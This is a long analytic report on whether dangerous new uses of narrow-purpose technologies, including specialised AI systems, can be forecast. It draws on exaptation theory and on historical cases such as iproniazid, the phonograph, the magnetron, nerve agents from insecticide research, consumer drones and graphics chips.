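# Forecasting dangerous capabilities that emerge from systems built for narrow purposes

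## Intended uses, later uses and dangerous capabilities

Iproniazid, sold as Marsilid, came out of a search for tuberculosis treatments in 1951 and within a few years became one of the first antidepressants. It is a standard example of a technology gaining an important use that its makers did not plan. Many such uses are welcome, but some do harm, and governments and companies want to foresee the harmful ones, including those of AI systems built for a single task. Whether anyone can do so depends on how often new uses appear, who finds them, and how effective organised forecasting is.

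Signs that iproniazid (Marsilid) might treat depression appeared early. *A Controlled Study of Efficacy of Iproniazid in Treatment of Depression*, a report on an early trial, credits a chemist named Fox with synthesizing the drug. In 1952, physicians at Sea View Hospital in New York gave it to tuberculosis patients, who became livelier and more sociable. TIME magazine reported that the patients ate ravenously and danced in the wards. According to *Role of serendipity in the discovery of classical antidepressant drugs* (López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues, 2022), the physicians considered these changes a side effect. Iproniazid also caused unpleasant reactions more often than the related drug isoniazid, and most doctors stopped using it.

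Five years later Nathan Kline and two colleagues at Rockland State Hospital tried iproniazid on psychiatric patients without tuberculosis. They knew that it kept mice moving after a dose of reserpine, a tranquilliser that normally immobilised them. López-Muñoz and colleagues describe 17 patients with schizophrenia and 7 with depression, of whom 70% improved greatly, whereas TIME reported good results in 12 of 14 patients with depression. Doctors adopted the drug before better figures were available. By one estimate, more than 400,000 people with depression took it within a year, although its only authorised use was still tuberculosis. It left the US market in 1961 after allegations that it caused jaundice and kidney damage.

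Marsilid was less clearly the first antidepressant than the usual story suggests. The Swiss company Geigy began selling imipramine, an unrelated antidepressant, in late 1957. Before Kline, the Cincinnati psychiatrist Max Lurie had studied isoniazid in psychiatric patients, and he may have coined the word "antidepressant" to describe its effect. The introduction to an interview with him, Samizdat Health's *The Enigma of Isoniazid* (2020), calls this work an unrecognised breakthrough.

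### Exaptation and adaptation

The term for this kind of change, "exaptation", comes from evolutionary biology. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, noticed that some biologists called a feature an "adaptation" only if natural selection had built it for its present role, while others used the word for any feature that was useful now, however it had arisen. They kept "adaptation" for the narrower meaning and coined "exaptation" for a useful feature that selection did not build for its current role.

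Gould and Vrba took one example from Darwin. The open seams in a newborn mammal's skull help it through the birth canal, and may even be indispensable. But the seams cannot have arisen to ease birth, because they also occur in young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg. In the better-known case of feathers, Gould and Vrba used a common hypothesis without vouching for it. On this hypothesis, feathers first kept an animal warm, later helped it catch insects, and only then served for flight, after which selection further improved them for flying. A complex feature is therefore usually a mixture of exaptation in its basic design and adaptation in its refinements.

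Dew, Sarasvathy and Venkataraman (2002), in *The Economic Implications of Exaptation*, applied the idea to technology. Their example is the compact disc, which James Russell designed to overcome the poor sound and wear of vinyl records. Researchers at his laboratory, who had large amounts of experimental data to store, began using it for computer storage, and the laboratory then refined it for data of any kind. Dew and colleagues argue that people choose a technology for only some of its effects, and that the others go unused until somebody exploits them, usually deliberately.

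In technology, exaptation means using an existing thing for a function that nobody designed or selected it for. Adaptation means improving a thing, or modestly extending it, within the function it already serves. Using Marsilid to treat depression was an exaptation. The New York surgeon David Bosworth kept using it for tuberculosis of the bone after others had stopped, which was at most an adaptation.

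### When a new use begins

The definitions are easy to apply to Marsilid because everyone knows how the story came out. They are harder to apply while a new use is still forming. Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio (2017), in *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, set out the difficulty with five imaginary cases about a cake pan:

1. A designer imagines using a cake pan as a flying toy.
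2. Children throw cake pans at each other.
3. A seller offers unmodified cake pans as flying discs, at a profit, and customers buy them.
4. A designer reworks the pan and invents the frisbee, but never sells it.
5. A company sells the frisbee and creates a new niche in the toy market.

Of these examples, the children throwing the pan is the hardest to classify as an exaptation or not. They may be using the pan as a frisbee, which would be a new function, or they may be throwing it as they would throw a snowball, in which case the pan has gained no new function.

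Andriani and colleagues decide which cases are exaptations by using a criterion from biology, where a feature counts as an exaptation only if it adds to fitness. They treat market demand as the economic counterpart of fitness. By that test, the third and fifth cases are exaptations, the first and fourth are not, and the second remains uncertain. The test does not depend on the inventor's intentions, which makes it easier to apply because sales are much easier to document. It also made it possible to count exaptations. In a sample of drugs, about 42% of emergent uses (those that appeared after a drug reached the market) were exaptive, meaning different in kind from the original use.

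Market demand is the wrong test for harmful uses, though. Someone who turns a product into a weapon but never sells it fails that test, just as the unsuccessful frisbee designer did, yet one such person may be enough to do serious damage. A forecaster concerned with danger therefore has to count modified products that have no buyers, and perhaps also ideas for modifications that nobody has carried out.

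Whether a forecast came in time also depends on the choice of threshold. Marsilid's new use began in 1952 if the threshold is the dancing patients, or in 1957 if it is demand from people with depression. A prediction made in 1955 would be three years late by the first date and two years early by the second.

### Capability, purpose, use and harm

People often misunderstand dangerous technology because they don't distinguish between what a system can do, what its makers built it for, what people do with it, and what harm follows. A capability is something a system can do if someone tries to make it, whether or not anyone has tried. For example, when Fox first made iproniazid, it could already lift the mood of many depressed patients, although nobody had yet given it to one. A capability is dangerous if it could cause serious harm when used or left unchecked.

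| | Marsilid | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Lifts mood in many people with depression | Present from 1951; first signs in 1952 |
| Purpose | Treatment of tuberculosis | 1951, and still the only authorised use in 1957 |
| Use | Widespread prescription for depression | 1957 onwards |
| Harm | Alleged jaundice and kidney damage | Withdrawal in the US in 1961 |

A forecast may concern any of the four, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another. Someone in 1952 might have correctly predicted that iproniazid would relieve depression but wrongly expected its side effects to keep doctors from prescribing it. Purposes also change. Once iproniazid's sales had shown that there was a market for such a drug, companies set out to make antidepressants, and Hoffmann-La Roche was selling isocarboxazid by 1959.

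Forecasts of capability, use and harm also require different evidence to settle them. A laboratory test can show that a system has a capability, but showing that people use that capability requires observing what they do. To establish harm, someone must then show that the use caused the injury.

AI cyberattacks show the same separation between capability, use and harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, cites a competition in which an AI agent demonstrated the capability to find 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also finds that criminal groups are actively using AI in their operations. The report is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more, and therefore how much harm to expect. It also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict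 usefulness or risk in the real world, so a forecast based only on those results covers capability but not use or harm.

### Specialised and general-purpose AI

A specialised AI system is one that developers build and train for one task or field, such as designing drugs or reading X-rays. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can do many kinds of task across different fields. Chatbots are a familiar example.

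Much current work on AI safety and regulation concentrates on general-purpose systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars from its scope. The obligations in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) depend on the same distinction. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that a model trained only to transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, even if its training took as much computing power as a general-purpose model's. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that weather models probably do not count either, and notes that the deciding criterion, "significant generality", is undefined.

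The boundary is least clear in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, and Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to other tasks. For example, a model trained to predict protein structure can also help to find binding sites for small molecules or to design certain peptides. That rule may be sensible for a survey of risks, but it cannot be used to study unexpected uses of specialised systems, because any system that gained one would be reclassified as general-purpose. The workable rule is to classify a system by what its developers built and trained it to do. Under that rule, both models are specialised, each in one field.

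This report uses general-purpose models only as a comparison, because an exaptation is a departure from an original function and a chatbot has no single function to depart from. Its developers want it to do things they have not thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably in such models, but discovering how able a broad system has become is different from discovering that a tuberculosis drug treats depression. The comparison is still useful because a general-purpose model may offer an easier route to the same harm as a specialised tool, in which case a warning about the tool would matter less.

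### Three kinds of surprise

A horizon scan is an organised search for early signs of developments that are not yet widely recognised. It usually produces a list of possible developments, with some judgement of which deserve attention first.

A list of possible uses can fail in three ways, each with a different remedy. It may omit a use entirely, in which case a wider search might help. It may include the use but rank it too low. The remedy then is better judgment, because a wider search would only make the use easier to overlook. Or people may expect the use and take it seriously but be wrong about when it will appear or where it will come from, so they need to keep watching after the list is finished.

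Edison's phonograph shows that a use can be listed but ranked low. Dew and colleagues recount that in 1878 he published ten possible uses for it in order of priority, with dictation first and the reproduction of music fourth. He sold the machine to offices for ten years, and other entrepreneurs turned it into the jukebox, its first major success. Dew and colleagues stress that the jukebox was not on Edison's list. Music was, however, so whether he had foreseen the use depends on how specifically it is described. Any claim that a scan caught or missed something is open to the same doubt.

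Military planners have studied surprise for longer than most, and they tend to blame it on how officials rank possibilities. The Defense Science Board (2009), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed a century of surprises in *Capability Surprise* and concluded that "rarely is there a case of true surprise". Someone had nearly always given a warning, but it was one among hundreds or thousands of possibilities. The Board thought the larger failure was in deciding which possibilities to act on. A news report on the study, *New Threats Must Drive Big DoD Changes (2009)*, lists ten reasons for surprise, including that officials did not imagine the impact, overlooked the warning among other possibilities, or imagined the event but thought it was years away.

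The Board's finding deserves some caution, because anyone who searches thousands of old warnings after an event will probably find one that fits. A warning that nobody could have distinguished from the rest at the time was not much of a forecast. The review is evidence that poor ranking is a common failure, but it is weaker evidence that unlisted uses are rare. This is especially so outside military affairs, since military planners have rivals to study and strong reasons to imagine the worst.

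The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), written for the US Army, sorts surprises into scientific breakthroughs, secret advances by another party, progress that comes faster than expected, and new applications of existing means. In 1940, for instance, Germany and Britain both had radar, but the British systems had greater range and accuracy. New applications are the type closest to exaptation, as in the German invasion of France, where the advantage came from how commanders grouped their tanks rather than from better tanks. The committee considers research spending particularly suited to guarding against breakthroughs and unexpectedly fast progress. It does not make that claim for new applications, which take creativity more than technical expertise.

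The same event can surprise people in different ways. In 1951, nobody searching for tuberculosis drugs was considering depression. Reports from Sea View recorded the effect on mood in 1952, but most physicians regarded it as a side effect. By 1957, a psychiatrist who had read Lurie was already familiar with the idea that a tuberculosis drug might relieve depression, and the surprise was that the drug was iproniazid rather than isoniazid.

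## Whether all the uses of a thing can be listed in advance

The biologist Stuart Kauffman, the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, the economist Roger Koppl and Teppo Felin, who studies business strategy, argue that nobody can list every use of even a simple object, such as a screwdriver, their usual example. If they are right, every list of a technology's possible uses is incomplete, however wide the search, and nobody can say how much is missing.

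### The screwdriver

Felin, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), in *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, list some uses of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, wedge open a door, open a can of paint or kill an assailant. On the end of a stick it becomes a fish spear, which the owner can rent out for 5% of the catch. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, add scraping putty off a window and propping up a sheet of plywood to keep the rain off a wet painting. They call the total number of uses "indefinite", because they reject any particular number but see no way of knowing that the number is infinite.

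The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A use depends on an object, a user and a setting together. A screwdriver opens a can of paint only for someone who has hands, a can and a reason to open it. Psychologists call such a possibility for action an "affordance".
2. Any object has many physical features, and each may serve some purpose. An engine block drives a car, but it is also heavy enough to hold down paper, its corners can crack coconuts and its cylinders can hold wine bottles.
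3. Nobody can deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not tell anyone that it cracks coconuts, and uses have no natural order that would show where to find the next one.
4. New settings keep appearing. In 1265 nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection.
5. Nobody can list the settings of the future, so nobody can list the uses that depend on them.

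Felin and colleagues also conclude that nobody can calculate the chance that a particular use will appear, because uses have no known sample space, the statistical term for the full set of possible outcomes. To give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, for example, one has to know that it can land in two ways. Dew, Sarasvathy and Venkataraman had already connected exaptation with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which people cannot attach probabilities to what may happen.

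### The premise that carries the weight

A list can be complete even if its items have no natural order. The world's capital cities have no natural order, and nobody can deduce Lima from Paris, yet any atlas lists them all. It also doesn't matter much that an object has many features, since that only makes the list longer.

The argument depends on the claim that settings have no fixed list. *Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which they do. It treats an affordance as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment, and describes each with a table of properties. One table gives the height and agility of nine people, and another records which of ten playgrounds suit basketball, soccer and volleyball. With a single ball there are 90 combinations of person and playground, and anyone could go through them to see which allow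 a dunk. Adding people and balls would increase the number of combinations, but it would still be finite.

Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman (2023), in *Creative evolution in economics*, try to support the claim about settings. They point out that what someone does with a screwdriver depends on who that person is, when and where they have it, and their state of mind, and they say that nobody can list these conditions either. Their reason is that any list would leave out something that somebody might imagine in a context nobody can state beforehand, but this is very nearly the conclusion they want to reach.

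History supports the premise better. A list of settings written in 1265 would have left out everything electrical, and there is no reason to think a list written today would do better over the next seven centuries. But this is much weaker evidence about a list meant to last two years.

### Proof or practical limit

Kauffman and Roli argue that set theory does not apply to uses that have yet to emerge. Two sets are identical only if they have the same members, and nobody can identify all the members of "the uses of a screwdriver". Since set theory underlies most of mathematics, they conclude that numbers and equations do not apply to these uses either.

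This goes too far, because a set can exist even if nobody knows its members. Nobody can name the people who will be born next century, yet demographers estimate how many there will be. Kauffman and Roli also consider an objection based on Laplace, who imagined an intellect able to calculate the whole future from the present state of every particle. They reply that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility", which limits their conclusion to what people can know and makes it easier to believe.

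In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, Palessandro (2026) offers proofs about something narrower, the variables that scientists will need in future to describe a physical system. These resemble uses in that a variable may become relevant only when circumstances change. In a finite system, one can in principle list every way of grouping the possible states, though the list soon becomes impractically long, since four states allow 15 groupings and ten allow 115,975. In an infinite system, no list can cover every grouping. Most of these groupings would have no physical meaning, so Palessandro then considers a smaller collection that can be listed, and asks whether anyone could tell which items on it will ever matter.

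The model amounts to an endless row of switches, each set on or off, and a display that copies one switch at a time. A switch matters if predicting the display ever requires knowing how that switch is set. In one version, the display copies the switches in order, so every switch eventually matters. In the other, a computer runs an endless series of numbered programs side by side, and the display copies a switch only if the program with the same number finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish, so no procedure can decide, for every switch, whether it will ever matter, even though the list of switches is complete. If a switch matters, anyone who waits long enough will see the display copy it, but there is no general way to establish that a switch will never matter.

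This proof assumes an unlimited row and unlimited time. It does not apply to screwdrivers, because tools and their users are finite over any period that a forecaster cares about. But Palessandro remarks that even a finite system can be infeasible to forecast in practice, because an exhaustive search would take more time, memory or energy than anyone has, and this may apply to tools.

Such practical limits can be severe. By Kauffman and Roli's figures, there are about 10^260 possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. If every particle in the universe had made one protein in each of the shortest intervals known to physics since the universe began, they would have made only about 10^140 by now. These proteins are easy to specify, because each is a sequence of 200 amino acids chosen from 20 kinds. It is much harder to know what each would do inside a living thing, so a complete list of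 objects can leave their uses almost entirely unknown.

The same distinction matters for AI. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, argue that current AI systems are somewhat unpredictable, but that their possibilities can be stated in advance. This claim is about the systems themselves, and it is consistent with the argument about screwdrivers. A program that designs proteins can produce only sequences from a known alphabet, but what people do with those sequences depends on circumstances outside the program.

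### New things from combinations of old ones

Kauffman has also tried to describe how novelty grows. His "theory of the adjacent possible" starts from the idea that the things which already exist limit what can appear next. An engine and a wing make an aeroplane possible, but neither would have been much help to someone who had only the other. *The TAP equation* (2022) turns the theory into a formula for how much the number of things changes from one period to the next:

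$$N_{t+1} - N_t = \sum_{k=2}^{N_t} a_k \binom{N_t}{k} - d\,N_t$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of things that exist at time $t$, and $d$ is the share of them that disappears in each period. The term in tall brackets is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $N_t$. The factor $a_k$ is the share of those combinations that yields something new. It normally falls as $k$ rises because more parts are harder to join.

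Ten items can form 45 pairs, 120 triples and, in all, 1,013 combinations of two or more. An eleventh item raises that total to 2,036. Each new thing can combine with everything already there, so growth is slow at first and later becomes faster than exponential. In the version of the equation for this growth that *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) examines, the number of things reaches infinity at a finite date, which cannot happen in a real economy. Even so, *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) claims that a simpler version roughly fits the growing complexity of molecules, living species and 2.5 million years of human tools.

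Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, criticises a version that Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues published in 2023 to explain the Industrial Revolution. It uses two factors: the share of combinations that are plausible, and the chance that a plausible one becomes a valuable new good in a given period. Koppl and colleagues set the chance at 0.0006. They set the plausible share at 0.69% for pairs, 0.31% for triples, 0.17% for groups of four and zero for anything larger. They also let 2.78% of single items be plausible candidates for modification. With these values, the equation gives the following results:

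| Existing items | Pairs | Triples | Groups of four | New goods expected per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 0.0008 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 230,300 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 | 4.4 |

A new good takes about 1,250 periods to appear in an economy with ten items, whereas more than four appear every period in an economy with a hundred. The growth over time looks like economic history, with a very long flat stretch and then a sudden rise.

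Diamond complains that Koppl and colleagues chose the values to produce that shape and then treated the good fit as evidence for the theory. He finds no other reason for a figure of 0.0006. He also objects to the limit of four, since even a pencil has at least five components: wood, paint, graphite, brass and an eraser. The pencil is a weaker example than it looks, because people can assemble a product in stages and the equation counts a finished part as one item. But his general complaint is sound, because doubling 0.0006 would double the number of new goods expected in the next period, so a forecaster cannot predict that number without measuring the 0.0006 independently.

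Diamond also objects that the equation leaves out inventors' choices. With the values fixed, neither perseverance nor a change in the law can alter the pace of invention, and Koppl and colleagues do call the Industrial Revolution "inevitable". Diamond replies that bad enough institutions could reduce both factors to zero. He is defending his own theory, that innovative entrepreneurs drive growth, but the omission matters even if that theory is wrong. Because the equation leaves people out, it cannot help a forecaster work out who will find a new use, or whether anyone will look for one.

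A simpler problem for the study of exaptation is that the equation counts things rather than uses. Tying a screwdriver to a stick increases the total because it makes a fish spear, but giving Marsilid to people with depression doesn't, because the pill is the same.

### Dangerous uses, physical limits and counts

A forecaster concerned with danger doesn't need a full list of uses. It doesn't matter that a screwdriver can stir coffee, and the use that does matter, killing an assailant, was one of the first six that Felin and colleagues wrote down. There are also fewer kinds of serious harm than kinds of use, so a forecaster can start with the harms and ask what might cause each one. This answers much of the argument, though a short list of harms does not guarantee a short list of routes to them. Dangerous uses, like any others, also depend on the setting. Nobody in 1265 could have included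 electrical fires among the dangers of a piece of metal. Palessandro's switches illustrate the same difficulty, since the list of candidates there is complete and the only difficulty is picking out the ones that will matter.

Known physical properties shorten the list further. A steel screwdriver will never serve as food or a lifebelt. Felin and colleagues accept such limits. They describe the possible directions of evolution as extremely numerous but not infinite, and they allow that people can list every option in some narrow settings. Exclusions are most reliable when a use depends on a simple quantity such as size or strength. Gruszczyński and colleagues give the example of a gap in a wall, which a person can pass through only if it is large enough for them.

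Ruling out a use is much less reliable when the object acts inside a complicated system. Chemists knew how to make iproniazid in 1951, but they could not infer from this how it would affect a patient's mood. Ruling out a use is also unreliable when the object can be combined with others. A screwdriver alone is too short to reach most fish, but someone could tie it to a stick and use it as a spear.

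One can also try to estimate how many new uses will appear without naming them. Kauffman and Roli would object that without a sample space there is no probability, and so no way to estimate the error. They think any prediction would be a guess, "possibly informed". But counting uses does not require describing each one. If a hundred more emergent uses appear for drugs like those Andriani and colleagues sampled, their figure of 42% makes 42 a reasonable first guess at how many will be exaptive.

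The guess assumes that future uses will arise in much the same way as past ones. Kauffman and Roli have a point here, because a new setting could change the rate, and the old figures would not show this. That is a good reason to allow a wide margin and to check such estimates against later events, but it falls well short of showing that they are worthless. A forecaster who refuses to make any estimate will in practice act as though the number were zero.

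### What leads people to a particular use

Devereaux and colleagues use two terms from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll to describe what guides people when they try out an object's possible uses. A person's *Umwelt* consists of their knowledge, their surroundings and the possibilities currently open to them. A *Suchbild*, or search image, is a pattern of beliefs about cause and effect that the person uses to work out what to do. On this account, two people may discover the same use but understand it differently, and someone who is told about a possibility may have to revise other beliefs before it makes sense.

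The history of iproniazid fits this account well. The tuberculosis physicians regarded the drug's influence on mood as a side effect, but Kline saw that it could be a treatment. As a psychiatrist he had a professional reason to care about mood, and the experiments on mice had given him a theory that made the drug worth trying.

A single case cannot show how strongly occupation and theory steer people in general, but this one suggests why a panel of specialists may overlook a use that is obvious to someone in another trade, apart from the common tendency to see an object only in its usual role. If the specialists are all looking for the same kinds of use, giving them more time may produce more uses of those kinds. Adding a psychiatrist to a panel of chest physicians would probably have done more to reveal Marsilid's psychiatric use than another year of meetings.

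### What remains open to a horizon scan

A scan cannot show that it has listed all of a technology's dangerous uses. Nobody can say what share of all possible uses a scan has found, because nobody knows the total. A list also goes out of date when the conditions of use change, even if the technology stays the same.

But Felin and colleagues' argument is about algorithms that would list every use, whereas a horizon scan is usually a group of people trying to list some that matter. Felin and colleagues say that people constantly find uses no algorithm could have listed. Their reasoning doesn't rule out people finding a few of these early.

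A time limit also helps. In Palessandro's model, no procedure can decide for every switch whether it will ever matter, but running the model for a thousand steps shows whether a switch will matter within that time. Forecasters cannot run the world ahead, so they will still miss things through ignorance or lack of imagination. But they can restrict a scan to one tool, a few groups of users, existing equipment and the next two years. This fixes most of the settings, which removes the main reason for thinking the list impossible. Such a scan offers no assurance about the tenth year, by which time someone may have built the equivalent of the first electrical connection.

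## Five technologies that gained major uses outside their purpose

A scan limited to the next two years is more feasible but will miss any use that takes longer to appear. Four of the five technologies described here had existed for more than three years before people took up the new use. The cases are Edison's phonograph, the radar magnetron, insecticide research, consumer drones and graphics chips. They differ in who found the new use, whether anyone had written it down beforehand, and what early signs there were.

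### The phonograph

Edison invented the phonograph in 1877. The next year, in *The Phonograph and Its Future*, he described the uses he thought probable and left the merely possible ones to the press. He expected its "main utility" to be letter-writing and other dictation, and he designed the standard machine for that purpose. A businessman would speak a letter onto a sheet of foil and post it, and the recipient would play it back. Edison also wrote that people would "undoubtedly" devote the phonograph to music. A friend might sing into it on a morning visit so that the owner could play the song for guests that evening, and a musical cabinet might one day reproduce the voice of the soprano Adelina Patti.

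Edison's 1878 article on the phonograph discusses music under its fifth heading, after letter-writing, dictation, books and education. Edison puts letter-writing and dictation first but does not rank the other uses. History of Information's *Edison Describes Future Uses for his Phonograph* gives a numbered list, with music fourth, that does not appear in the article, and Dew and colleagues treat the list's order as Edison's order of priority.

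According to the Library of Congress, Edison put the phonograph aside in 1878 to work on the light bulb and returned to it only in 1887, so Dew and colleagues must be wrong that he spent ten years selling it to offices. In June 1888, with an improved machine almost ready, Edison declared in *The Perfected Phonograph* that his predictions of ten years earlier were "now verified".

The phonograph sold badly as an office dictation machine. Recording History's *The Cultural Impact of Recorded Music* describes how the Pacific Phonograph Company put a coin-operated phonograph in a saloon in late 1889, following the example of coin-operated pianos and music boxes. The machine could play only one song. Louis Glass of the company reported that each of his two machines earned about $1,000 in five months. At five cents a play, that is about 20,000 plays per machine, or 130 a day.

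These takings were an early sign that anyone in the business could see, but some considered them a distraction. In January 1891 The Phonogram, a trade magazine, printed a warning that coin machines were drawing managers away from the "more legitimate business" of placing phonographs in offices, and that companies relying on the coins would find they had made a "fatal mistake". The same issue described a factory in Jersey City that was turning out thousands of musical recordings a month. Sound Beat's *Phonograph History* adds that Edison himself spoke out against the trend, while the small firms that made cylinders pursued it for the money. Music was already on the list of uses, so the companies needed to rank it higher once the takings came in, not to make the list longer.

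### The radar magnetron and the microwave oven

A magnetron is a vacuum tube that generates microwaves. British physicists built a powerful version for radar in 1940, and the American company Raytheon became a major producer. In the usual story, which the American Physical Society repeats, the Raytheon engineer Percy Spencer was standing near an active radar set when he noticed that a candy bar in his pocket had melted. He then tried popcorn and an egg. Andriani and colleagues use the episode as an example of exaptation.

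Their source, Osepchuk (1984), calls the candy bar story a legend in *A History of Microwave Heating Applications*. Engineers who had worked under Spencer remembered that many people discovered the heating effect gradually, some by noticing warmth near the tubes by chance and others by experimenting deliberately. The idea of cooking with radio waves was also older than the radar magnetron. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A History of the Microwave Oven*, Westinghouse cooked steak and potatoes at the 1933 Chicago World's Fair between two metal plates attached to a shortwave transmitter.

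Raytheon also had a strong reason to look for new uses. Invention & Technology's *The Greatest Discovery Since Fire* reports that in early 1945 its head, Laurence Marshall, expected to lose at least half the company's revenue when the war ended. He asked his senior staff what to do next, and Spencer suggested an oven. This was a product-first search, in which people start with a product and look for uses for it. Osepchuk describes tube manufacturers doing the same during the Depression, and again after 1962, when the US Department of Defense cut its orders. Falling orders at a company with specialised equipment, which outsiders can often see, may therefore be a sign that a search for new uses is about to begin.

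Many experts were discouraging. Osepchuk quotes a 1949 assessment that microwaves were unlikely to do much to lower the high voltages needed to heat food with radio waves. By then Spencer had applied for a patent claiming to hard-boil an egg with one-eighteenth of the usual energy, and Raytheon had sold ovens to restaurants.

The experts wrongly expected the oven not to work, but a forecast of slow early sales would have been correct. The first production model weighed 670 pounds, cost more than $2,000 and needed a plumber to connect its cooling water. According to Invention & Technology, Raytheon stopped making ovens at the end of 1948, tried again in 1953 and had sold only 10,000 by 1967, at a loss. Another company's home model, priced at about $1,200, sold poorly in 1955. An affordable oven became possible when a Japanese company offered a magnetron for less than $25, compared with $300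 for Raytheon's.

According to the Library of Congress (2021), the microwave oven did not spread into ordinary homes until more than two decades after Spencer received his patent in January 1950. Forecasters did not predict this timing. In the 1960s the engineer E. W. Herold expected microwave heating to do well in industry but thought home microwave cooking was a long way off. Osepchuk considers Herold's analysis of the trends sound but his dates no better than anyone else's.

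### Insecticide research and nerve agents

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides in December 1936 when he made a compound that was extremely poisonous to people as well as insects. Within weeks, a slight exposure made him and an assistant ill. A German decree of 1935 required companies to report inventions of possible military value, so IG Farben informed the army. After a demonstration in 1937, the army made the work secret and began developing the compound, later called tabun, as a weapon. A factory in Silesia was producing it by 1942. Germany never used it in battle, and the Allies understood what it was only when they captured stocks in 1945.

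In the 1950s, Ranajit Ghosh, a chemist at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, was looking for insecticides when he found another group of highly poisonous compounds. ICI put one on sale in 1954 but soon withdrew it because it was too dangerous. The findings also went to Porton Down, the British government's chemical weapons laboratory, and Britain shared them with the United States. American scientists then developed the nerve agent VX from this work, and the United States began large-scale production in 1961.

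The first discovery was more surprising than the second. In 1936 nobody seems to have predicted that insecticide research would yield a new class of weapon. By the 1950s governments knew that it could, and specialists at Porton Down understood at once what ICI had found. Still, the German decree shows that officials expected civilian research to produce something useful to the army, although they could not have known what. Because the decree imposed a duty to report, they learned of the 1936 discovery without having to predict it.

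A reporting system can help people trying to prevent harm learn of dangerous discoveries early, but the German system also helped turn a discovery into a weapon. Whether such a system reduces danger depends on who receives the reports.

Tabun also doesn't fully fit the definition of exaptation, because it never became a commercial insecticide. The army took over a research finding, which a forecaster who watched only products on the market would have missed.

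### Consumer drones

In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, a small ready-to-fly drone for hobbyists and aerial photography. By August 2014 the Islamic State group was publishing footage it had shot with a consumer drone while scouting a Syrian air base. In October 2016 the group killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq with a drone the size of a model aeroplane that it had rigged to explode. Within months it was regularly dropping small munitions from modified consumer drones around Mosul. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies used modified commercial drones in very large numbers.

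*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) lists swarms of armed drones among the forecasts that writers made in the 1990s for 2020. As listed, the forecast describes purpose-built munitions and doesn't mention consumer products. Kott and Perconti shortened and reworded the forecasts they collected, so the original books may have been more specific, but the list fits the idea that forecasters foresaw armed drones without foreseeing that consumer products would be adapted for the purpose.

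That idea is only partly right, because other people had already worried about hobby aircraft. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo acquired radio-controlled helicopters in the 1990s, and in 2011 the FBI arrested a Massachusetts man who planned to fly model aircraft carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. These warnings were about single attacks by terrorists, while the military forecasts were about large numbers of weapons, presumably from arms manufacturers. Neither described what happened in Ukraine, where armies bought consumer products by the thousand and converted them.

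A government that mistakenly expected armed swarms to come from arms manufacturers would have watched defence budgets and weapons exports, with little reason to watch electronics shops or ask DJI what its customers were doing.

### Graphics chips

In 1999 Nvidia began selling a chip for video games that it called a graphics processing unit, or GPU. To draw a three-dimensional scene quickly, a chip has to do the same simple arithmetic on many points at once. Training a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers, also consists largely of simple arithmetic that a chip can do in parallel.

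By the early 2000s, some researchers were running scientific calculations on graphics cards by writing them as drawing tasks. Two researchers ran a neural network on a graphics card in 2004. In 2005, another group trained a small network on one about three times as fast as on an ordinary processor. Ian Buck, a member of that group, later led the development of CUDA, software that Nvidia released in 2007 so that programmers could use its chips for general calculation.

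In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. They had trained it for about six days on two gaming graphics cards. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The result changed most people's minds, and within a few years most researchers in the field were using graphics chips.

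Anyone who searched the literature in 2006 could have listed neural networks among the uses for graphics chips. Ranking them near the top would have been much harder, because neural networks were unfashionable and CUDA's obvious customers were scientists and engineers with large simulations to run. A forecaster would have had to be right about both the future of neural networks and the chip.

### The cases compared

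| | Phonograph | Magnetron | Insecticide research, 1936 | Consumer drones | Graphics chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Office dictation | Radar | Killing insects | Hobby flying and photography | Video games |
| Later use | Recorded music | Cooking | Nerve agents | Weapons | Training neural networks |
| Years between | 12 | 5 to a patent application, at least 30 to common home use | Less than 1 | Nearly 4 | 6 to a first trial, 13 to wide adoption |
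| Who found it | A regional phonograph company | The manufacturer's engineers | The company's chemist, then the army | An armed group | Researchers |
| Written down beforehand? | Music yes, coin machines no | Cooking with radio waves, publicly demonstrated in 1933 | No known prediction | Armed drones yes, hobby aircraft only as a terrorist threat | Yes, from 2004 |
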